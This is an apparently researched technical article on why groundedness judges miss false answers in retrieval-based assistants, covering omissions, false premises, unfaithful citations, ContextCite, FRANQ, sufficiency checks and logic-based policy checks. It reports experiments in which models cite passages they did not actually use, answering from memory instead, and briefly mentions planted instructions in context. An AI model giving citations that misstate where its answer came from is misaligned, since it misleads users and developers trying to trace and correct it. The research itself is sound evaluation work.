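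The assistant's 87 documents include British clinical guidelines as well as Tanzanian national standards. A nurse in Zanzibar who asked which procedures a midwife may perform could get an answer that holds only in the UK. If the answer didn't mention a country, it could match the British text closely and pass. Magesh and colleagues would call such an answer misgrounded, but their graders knew which jurisdiction each question was about. The developer would have to give an automated judge each source's country and the user's location.

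### A true statement that isn't an answer

In *MAM-AI*, the developer asked the system twice about the same patient, a 20-year-old in the second trimester of pregnancy. When the question described "severe nausea", the system retrieved a section on treatment, and its answer named three antiemetics (drugs against vomiting) and a full set of tests. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the system retrieved a definition, a student exercise and a general passage. This time it answered that "an antiemetic will be given" and named no drug.

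The vague answer is true and its sources support it, so a groundedness judge should pass it, even though a nurse who asks for treatment options needs to know which drug to give. A separate relevance score, like the one in Amazon Bedrock, might not catch the problem either, because the answer is about the right treatment for the right condition. The document collection contained the better passage both times, but a judge given only the retrieved text can't detect that.

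### A false premise in the question

Suppose a shop doesn't take back worn shoes, and a customer asks its assistant, "Since you take back worn shoes, how will I get my money?" The assistant replies that the shop will refund the card used for the purchase. The reply is true and grounded, but the customer may now post back a pair that the shop won't accept. The judge misses this because it checks only the claims in the answer, and the false claim is in the question.

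*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how models without retrieved text handle questions that contain errors. Some questions had one false premise, some contradicted themselves, and some combined several errors. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were 30 to 60 percentage points less accurate on these questions than on correct questions about the same facts.

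The researchers also grade responses on a scale from 1 to 5. A response gets 1 if it accepts and reinforces the false claim, 2 if it ignores the error and answers incorrectly, and 3 if it identifies some errors but contradicts itself. It gets 4 if it identifies most of the errors but doesn't properly answer the question, and 5 if it corrects the user and then answers. The shop assistant's reply doesn't fit this scale neatly because it ignores the customer's mistake but contains no false statement, which is also why a judge would pass it.

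To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues have a model split the question into single facts and check whether each is true and whether any two conflict. The model then drafts a plan for correcting the user, criticises it in a second role and settles any disagreement in a third. The method relies on the model's existing knowledge, so it can help with public facts but not with a shop's rules.

A groundedness judge could borrow the first step and check the question's premises against the context. It should fail an answer on these grounds only when the context contradicts a premise and the answer doesn't correct it. Most premises, such as "I bought these boots on Monday", won't appear in the shop's documents, so a judge that required support for them would fail almost every answer.

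### A missing fact

An answer can also mislead by leaving out a separate fact. If a nurse asked for the maintenance dose of magnesium sulfate, an assistant could give the right dose but omit the signs that mean the nurse should withhold it. Adding this warning could make a dangerous answer safe, but it wouldn't raise the groundedness score, which would already be perfect because the source supported every claim.

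To measure omissions, researchers need a complete list of what an answer should contain, and few subjects have one. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 motor racing, where public timing data cover every race in detail. Models had to explain decisions such as stopping for new tyres before a rival did. For each decision, a program derived the facts that a good explanation should include, such as the laps on which the drivers stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained. Santillana then calculated three scores:

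precision P = supported claims / claims made

coverage C = listed facts stated correctly / all listed facts

combined score = 2PC / (P + C)

The Ragas score essentially measures precision. A model that makes one safe statement gets a precision of 1, however much it leaves out. The results are for explanations in Portuguese.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
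| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |

Grok had the highest precision, though only by 0.001, and the lowest combined score because it covered less than half of the facts. Claude had the lowest precision but the highest combined score. A developer who chose a model by its groundedness score alone would have picked the least complete one.

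Grok left out less in English, where it ranked first by covering 0.84 of the facts and made about nine claims per answer, compared with four in Portuguese. The English comparison is less even because a content filter blocked about a third of the prompts for Grok and DeepSeek. Santillana found the same mismatch between precision and coverage in weather forecasts, where DeepSeek was both the least precise and the most complete of five models in English.

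Asking for more detail didn't reliably increase coverage. When the prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved. Grok's coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana reports that failed scoring requests had counted as zero coverage in some runs until rescoring corrected this. A similar fault could explain part of Grok's drop.

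The coverage score gives every listed fact the same weight, so it doesn't show how often a missing fact would have changed the conclusion. The precision score is also incomplete, because the program checks only certain types of claim. One answer named a driver who wasn't in the data and still got a perfect score.

A live assistant has no complete list of relevant facts, and most of the text it retrieves doesn't belong in the answer. Developers can still test in advance whether a change makes answers more complete. At first, *MAM-AI* avoided many questions by telling the nurse to send the patient to a doctor. A new prompt addressed the user as a clinician and asked for concrete first steps before any referral. In the table, the first three rows come from 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, and the last two come from 2,989 questions for which the model received the right passages.

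| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the question | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| Key facts covered | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Answers with unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
| Answers that contradicted the passages | 51 | 44 |

The new prompt doubled the share of key facts covered but also nearly doubled the number of unsupported additions. The overall rate of ungrounded answers rose from 2.6% to 3.3%. The old prompt was better if judged only by that rate, but it left a third of the nurses' questions unanswered.

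One model flagged possible failures, and another sorted them and discarded those that were only omissions or refusals. The number of discarded refusals fell from 27 to 7. Including the developer's estimate of the failures the first model had missed raised the rates of ungrounded answers to 19.1% and 23.1%. *MAM-AI* treats these estimates as unreliable because sound medical advice counts as unsupported whenever it goes beyond the three passages supplied.

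Completeness and groundedness don't always conflict. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, got its best results on both with a further prompt that added a structure for the consultation. It covered 55.3% of the key facts in the Kenyan cases, and only 1.0% of its answers to the other questions were ungrounded. The small model, which runs on a phone or tablet, is less able to add detail without inventing some of it.

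### Support does not show use

Readers may assume that a model got its information from the source it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this assumption unverified. A groundedness judge doesn't test it, which is why Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model also used the document.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into a document that didn't support it and asked the question again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that text, along with two others, for the fact that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

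| Document that received the added words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Relevant document, not cited before | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Document already cited for another statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

The table counts only cases where the second answer repeated the original words. The 57% rate applies to documents the researchers altered, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

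An altered document might have contained enough information to produce the answer. To test this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered document and gave it only that document. The model reproduced its statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given the documents it originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably weren't enough on their own, but the low rate even with the originally cited documents shows how unstable the model's answers were.

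Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When they added four words to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, the model switched to citing that passage for 14.0% of claims on questions from the same dataset and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. They counted every claim, including those where the original words didn't reappear, so the 14.0% isn't directly comparable with the 57%.

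Khan and Bhuyan also added a check without any planted words, which matters most for passages the answer already cites elsewhere. The model had cited all of these passages before the planting, and it cited between 79% and 90% of them afterward if any citation in the answer counts. The rate was 11% to 20% if only citations for the planted claim count.

Even a switched citation has more than one possible explanation. In one case the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon in which the Joker appears, and the model cited the summary for Ledger's role as the Joker. The model may have drawn the answer from its training and then cited a passage with matching words, or it may have followed its instruction to answer from the passages, since the summary now contained those words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often each explanation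 applies.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a test that is easier to interpret. They changed a number in the passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. A model that still gave the old number was relying on memory instead of the passages. Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four largest of these models cited a source for at least 89% of the claims they made from memory.

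The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Models seem more likely to ignore a passage that looks implausible, so the rate for ordinary sources may be closer to the lowest figure.

An entailment model could not tell the claims made from memory apart from the rest. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the test itself, since a model that answers from memory will pick a source that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds for ordinary traffic, where the cited page does support the claim. In their experiment, however, the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so a good judge should have rejected those claims. The result therefore also reflects the weakness of the entailment models they used.

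An answer supported by a true source isn't wrong just because the model never used that source. Whether the model used it matters more to someone trying to explain or correct the system. A shop that edits a page expects the assistant's answers to change too, but they won't if the model relies on memory. A groundedness judge can catch this only after the edit, when the answers no longer match the page. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or list its memory as the source.

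### Testing use by removing text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure which parts of the context led a model to write a statement. Their method, also called ContextCite, works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, typically about half.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to give the same answer from what remains, and repeat with other random selections.
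4. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood from the sentences present.

If f is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

where v is 1 for a sentence that remains and 0 for one that was removed. The weight w is that sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For one context with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough.

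ContextCite can help a developer find where a mistake began, which a test of support can miss. If the shop's assistant misreads the sentence about refunds and promises cash, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite should still give the refund sentence a high score. The method also ranked planted instructions as the most influential part of the context in over 95% of tests. Llama 3 8B checked its own answers more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole context.

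ContextCite is less useful for detecting answers from memory. On the Qwen2.5-7B claims in Abbas and colleagues' study, its AUROC was 0.507, about the same as guessing. They suggest that removing a passage may barely affect the answer if another passage contains the same fact or the model can produce it from memory. A passage's measured contribution therefore doesn't establish whether the answer came from it.

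Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the context worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this comparison mostly measures whether the model could already produce the fact without the context. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but when given the altered passage, it followed that passage in 191 of those cases. At best, 45% of the detector's flags were right, so Abbas and colleagues consider it too inaccurate to act on.

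### Whether a live system can test use

Running ContextCite on every answer would take a lot of computing power. With 32 selections that each keep about half of the context, the answering model has to process roughly 16 times as much source text as it did for the answer. It doesn't have to generate new text, and running the 32 calculations in parallel saves time but not computation. Using more selections can improve the scores further, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested up to 256. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for a related method that removes one source at a time. One of its shortcuts is to use a smaller model in place of the original, but the results then match the original model less closely.

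Attention is a signal that takes less computation to obtain, because the model has already calculated it by the time the answer is finished. When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier part of the text a weight, and it does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) averages these weights over all heads and layers and adds them up for each source sentence. If no source sentence gets much weight, the method treats the generated sentence as poorly grounded.

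On medical summaries, this score had an AUROC of 0.77 for detecting unsupported sentences from a medical model, but only 0.59 for those from a general one. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the medical model's output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Yan and colleagues tested whether low attention predicts unsupported sentences, so these results don't show that the score distinguishes sources the model used from those it didn't.

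Attention can also be misleading. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives an example in which some heads put high weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the context. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer would have to test this method again for each answering model.

ContextCite requires the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and the attention method requires the model's internal weights. Providers of closed models often don't share either. Changing a number and asking again requires only the model's written answers, so it works with any model. But it doubles the number of answers to generate, and it applies only where the answer and the passages share a number. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, they shared one for about 70% of answers to short factual questions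 and 16.5% of longer explanations.

The shop could run this last test on a small sample of past questions. It would change 14 days to 17 in the retrieved page, ask again, and see whether the assistant still answered 14.

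## Checks that test more than grounding

Other checks can catch some of the false answers that a groundedness judge passes. For example, a developer can check whether the same context contains an answer at all. But when the context itself is wrong, as with the 30-day rule, catching the error requires information from another source.

### Whether the context can answer the question

Before the answering model writes anything, a second model can check whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

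The check needs no reference answer. The researchers labelled 115 difficult cases by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. An entailment model, which was given the right answer and tested whether the context entailed it, agreed with 83%.

When the context is insufficient, the answering model often has to guess, and a groundedness judge should fail many of the guesses. Checking sufficiency first lets the system search again or ask the customer a question instead of writing an answer that it then has to block. Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient, so the check can also catch contradictions that a groundedness judge misses. If the shop's returns page gave 30 days and its FAQ gave 14, a judge might pass either answer, but a sufficiency check should stop both.

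The check can't detect that a page is outdated when it is the only page in the context. It uses only the question and the context, and the definition of sufficiency deliberately allows the plausible answer to be wrong. "You have 30 days" is a plausible answer, so the old returns page counts as sufficient.

Refusing every question whose context is insufficient would also lose correct answers. The large models in the study answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and others it could answer using knowledge from its training. The team therefore trained a simple formula to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency verdict and the model's confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma 2 on one set of multi-step questions, adding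 the sufficiency verdict brought no improvement.

A small model can judge whether a document answers a question. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to do this in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. The table shows how often each model was right. The first two datasets contain questions about Wikipedia passages and news articles, and the other two come from search tests on Covid-19 research and on arguments about controversial topics.

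| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa-large encoder, trained | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| ModernBERT-base encoder, trained | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% |

Both encoders beat the prompted Llama model in every comparison and came within 10 points of GPT-4o. ModernBERT-base needs about a thirtieth of Llama's computation. The paper's headline saving of up to 1,000 times is presumably relative to much larger models. Abbes and colleagues tested only single documents, and their encoders don't check for contradictions, so they wouldn't flag the disagreement between the shop's two pages.

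### Control of the sources

The shop could prevent the 30-day answer by managing its documents better. Each page could have a named owner and a review date, and the owner would remove a page from the search index once another page replaced it. The retrieval step could then skip any page that was overdue for review. Checking the date would add almost no delay. Fadeeva and colleagues recommend selecting and monitoring sources carefully, because retrieved documents may be biased, outdated or wrong.

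A review date shows only that someone looked at the page. An employee might correct a spelling mistake, renew the date and leave the old rule in place. A strict age limit would also remove old pages that are still correct. Withdrawing the returns page leaves copies of the rule in help articles and newsletters, so whoever changes a rule has to search the whole collection for it. Even that search would not have helped with *Reynolds*, a valid court opinion that described an overruled standard.

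### The answering model's uncertainty

If a model is unsure of an answer, the answer is more likely to be false. FRANQ, the detector built by Fadeeva and colleagues, combines this signal with a grounding score. It treats grounded and ungrounded claims separately because they go wrong for different reasons. A model may take a grounded claim from the wrong part of a passage, while an ungrounded claim depends on what the model remembers. For long answers, FRANQ works in five steps:

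1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Use AlignScore to estimate the probability g that the passages support a claim.
3. Estimate the probability t₁ that the claim is true if it is grounded. The raw figure is the probability that the answering model gave to the claim's words when it had the passages.
4. Estimate the probability t₂ that the claim is true if it is ungrounded. The raw figure is the probability that the model gives to the same words without the passages.
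5. Calibrate t₁ and t₂, then combine them:

score = g × t₁ + (1 − g) × t₂

FRANQ treats a short answer as one claim. For steps 3 and 4, it has the model answer the question several times and measures how much the answers differ.

Calibration is necessary because the raw figures are not chances of being true. A long claim gets a low probability simply because it has many words. Fadeeva and colleagues took claims with known labels (y = 1 for true, 0 for false) and raw scores u, and found the function f that never decreases and minimises

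Σ (f(uᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Calibration turns a raw score into roughly the share of true claims among labelled claims with similar scores. The main version of FRANQ fits one calibration function to grounded claims and another to ungrounded ones. Adding more labels helped little beyond about 120 short answers, or 300 claims from long answers.

Suppose FRANQ scores two of the shop assistant's claims, using invented figures. For "you have 30 days", g is 0.97, t₁ is 0.95 and t₂ is 0.40, so the score is 0.93. For "return postage is free", g is 0.05, t₁ is 0.95 and t₂ is 0.60, so the score is 0.62. The postage claim scores much higher than it would on grounding alone, but the false 30-day claim still scores higher because the model has no information about last month's decision.

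The next table gives FRANQ's prediction rejection ratio (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), averaged over four sets of short questions.

| Answering model | Grounding score alone | Best single uncertainty measure | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

Most of the improvement over the grounding score comes from using uncertainty, and combining uncertainty with the grounding score adds at most 0.022. However, the best single measure varied between models, while FRANQ used the same measures for all of them.

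Results on long answers were lower and less consistent. The main version scored between 0.184 and 0.354, and the grounding score between 0.058 and 0.233. A version that calibrated grounded and ungrounded claims together scored 0.401 on Gemma 4B's answers but −0.047 on Llama 8B's, so a developer would need to test the calibration on the model in use. FRANQ's good result on corrupted passages also came from a special version, which used the model's confidence without the passages in step 3 as well. A developer would only choose that version if they suspected the sources.

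FRANQ added an average of 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds Llama 3B took to answer short questions. Like ContextCite, it needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, so it won't work with many closed models.

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared detectors by how well they identified incorrect answers, rather than ungrounded ones, in six RAG applications. One detector, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), combines a model's rating of its own answer with word probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The others were a prompted GPT-4o-mini and three trained judges: Lynx, Prometheus and HHEM, which scores consistency with the context. TLM was among the best two on every dataset. Only TLM and GPT-4o-mini were much use on questions that required counting or arithmetic, and no detector did very well on simplified explanations of difficult topics.

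Cleanlab makes TLM and also published the benchmark on its website (Sardana and Mueller, 2025). The code is public, so others can repeat the test. Lynx has results for only two of the six datasets because its training data included the other four.

The benchmark doesn't fully separate whether an answer is true from whether the context supports it, either. In the set of explanations, "incorrect" included claims that the context didn't support. One rejected answer placed nitrogen-fixing bacteria on the roots of corn and wheat, while the context placed them on the roots of legumes, so a groundedness judge should have caught it too. The results therefore don't show how well TLM would detect an answer that repeats a false claim from its source.

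### Searching for independent evidence

A checker can also look for evidence that the answering system didn't retrieve. Typically, a model splits the answer into claims, writes search queries for each one, reads the results and gives a verdict. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to do this for a whole answer, grouping related claims and reusing evidence it has already found. A search can catch an answer that repeats a false or outdated source on a public matter, such as an overruled abortion standard. It won't find the shop's 14-day rule unless the shop has published it, and it may find old copies of the 30-day rule.

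A search model's "true" labels can be much more reliable than its "false" ones. When Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to label claims, about 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. This was partly because real errors were rare, which also makes a groundedness judge's flags less reliable. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but blocking every claim that a search model rejects could still remove many true ones.

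*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that McCleary and Ghawaly found a search agent's accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. The paper also describes tests of FIRE, a system that decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again. Small models running FIRE repeated nearly identical queries, and forcing them to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy. In other work the paper describes, a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia.

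Checking a text can cost far more than generating it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an agent that checked articles written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 18 cents per article, 13 times as much as generating the article. Search fees made up almost two-thirds of the checking cost. At this price, checking 10,000 answers a month would cost the shop about $1,800, though its answers are presumably shorter than articles. *HALLMARK* (2026), a paper on checking bibliographic citations, found that agents cost two to five times as much as a single model call without a proportional gain in accuracy. Simple rules cost about a hundredth as much as language models.

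Searches also take time, and OpenAI's check took a median of 7 seconds even with its faster model. The shop may do better with a direct lookup. If the software that processes returns rejects parcels after 14 days, a lookup can compare the assistant's answer with that setting in milliseconds. But a developer has to build a lookup for each kind of fact.

### Rules checked by logic

Some policies are precise enough for software to check answers against them using formal logic. Amazon Bedrock has offered this since 2025 as Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the method. The customer uploads a policy document, and a language model translates its rules into formal logic. The customer's staff can then inspect and correct the translation.

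When an answer arrives, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of rules) returns a verdict:

- Valid: the rules and premises entail the conclusion.
- Invalid: they entail its opposite.
- Satisfiable: they entail neither, so the conclusion could be true or false.
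- Impossible: the premises contradict the rules.

In the paper's example, a park's low-season admission fee is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay $10 for processing the discount, and a 10% tax brings their total to $35.75. Visitors can also pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. This answer is right for someone paying only in cash, but with 15 credits the total comes to $35.34. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had wrongly judged the answer valid.

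The check compares answers with the uploaded policy and ignores the retrieved passages, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*. If the shop's policy contained the 14-day rule, the check could catch the 30-day answer even though the returns page supports it. If the shop had created the policy from the old returns page, the check would mark the same answer as valid.

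AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". These guarantees apply to the solver's reasoning, but the language models that do the translation can make mistakes. The check also covers only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check might find this claim valid if the policy cannot record that a note is fake.

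An and colleagues tested several methods on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each one three times.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Three prompted judges, all agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% |

The paper's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, because only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and this one rejected or declined to confirm 85% of the valid answers. If 8% of the shop's answers broke its policy and these rates carried over, about 1.0% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 1.4% for the three agreeing judges, but the judges would approve more than twice as many answers as the logic check. A shoe shop might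 prefer the judges, while a bank whose chatbot could wrongly promise an interest-free loan might prefer the logic check.

On 62 test cases about Ryanair's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But the corrections took several hours, and the team had used some of the test cases while making them. The team also found that two rules conflicted, and a groundedness judge could have passed an answer based on either one. One rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while the other granted refunds to passengers denied boarding.

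Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and needs the complete answer, so it can't run while the answer streams. It works only in English and returns findings without blocking anything. Developers who run the check within a model request have to mark the text they want checked. If they forget, Bedrock skips the check without reporting an error. AWS recommends sending the answer to the check in a separate request, where marking is optional.

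### Checking a sample by hand

Staff can compare a sample of answers with what they know to be true. An employee who handles returns knows about the 14-day limit, whatever the website says. The review adds no waiting time because it happens after customers have received their answers, but that also makes it too late to correct those answers before they are sent. Estimating the error rate takes hundreds of labels, and a rare but serious error may not appear among them. The employee also has to judge each answer by the current rule, because checking it against the returns page would only repeat the groundedness check more slowly.

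The shop could also ask its assistant a fixed list of questions every night and compare the replies with known answers. If the list included the return period, this check would catch the 30-day error the night after someone updated the expected answer. People can forget to update the list as easily as a web page, but if different people are responsible for each, the error would go unnoticed only if both forgot.

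Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, creates known answers without human labelling. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties, dates and rents in a set of leases, and uses templates to turn them into documents. The right answer to a question such as how much monthly rent a landlord receives comes from the database. This tests whether a system can find and combine facts, but Roig notes that success doesn't guarantee good results on real documents. The method also doesn't test outdated sources, because the documents always agree with the database. A developer could add that test by changing some facts in the database after generating the documents.

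### Is a search just another grounding check?

A sceptic could object that searching doesn't test truth either. The checker finds new text and decides whether it supports the claim, which is a grounding check against a different context. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of search agents, uses this kind of check. It runs no searches of its own and marks an answer as incorrect if the web pages the answer cites don't support it. Even Fadeeva and colleagues define a true claim as one that "established, verifiable knowledge" supports. The new text could be wrong too, and checking it would take more text.

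Some contexts are better than others for checking a claim, depending on whether the second source would be different if the claim were false. Suppose the shop's judge passes 1,000 answers, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. An independent source confirms 90% of the true answers (855) and 4% of the false ones (2). Only about 0.2% of the confirmed answers are then false, compared with 5% before. If the second source is a copy of the first, it confirms all 1,000, and 5% of them are still false.

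Real sources usually fall somewhere in between. Websites copy from each other, and two pages by the same employee may contain the same misunderstanding, so several matching search results can be little better evidence than one. The returns software is a better second source for the shop because it would start rejecting parcels on day 15 whether or not anyone had edited the website.

The chain of sources also ends somewhere. The return period is 14 days because management decided so, and a signed record of that decision needs little further support. A checker that read the record would still be comparing two texts, but the record would be wrong only if someone had written the decision down incorrectly or management had since changed it.
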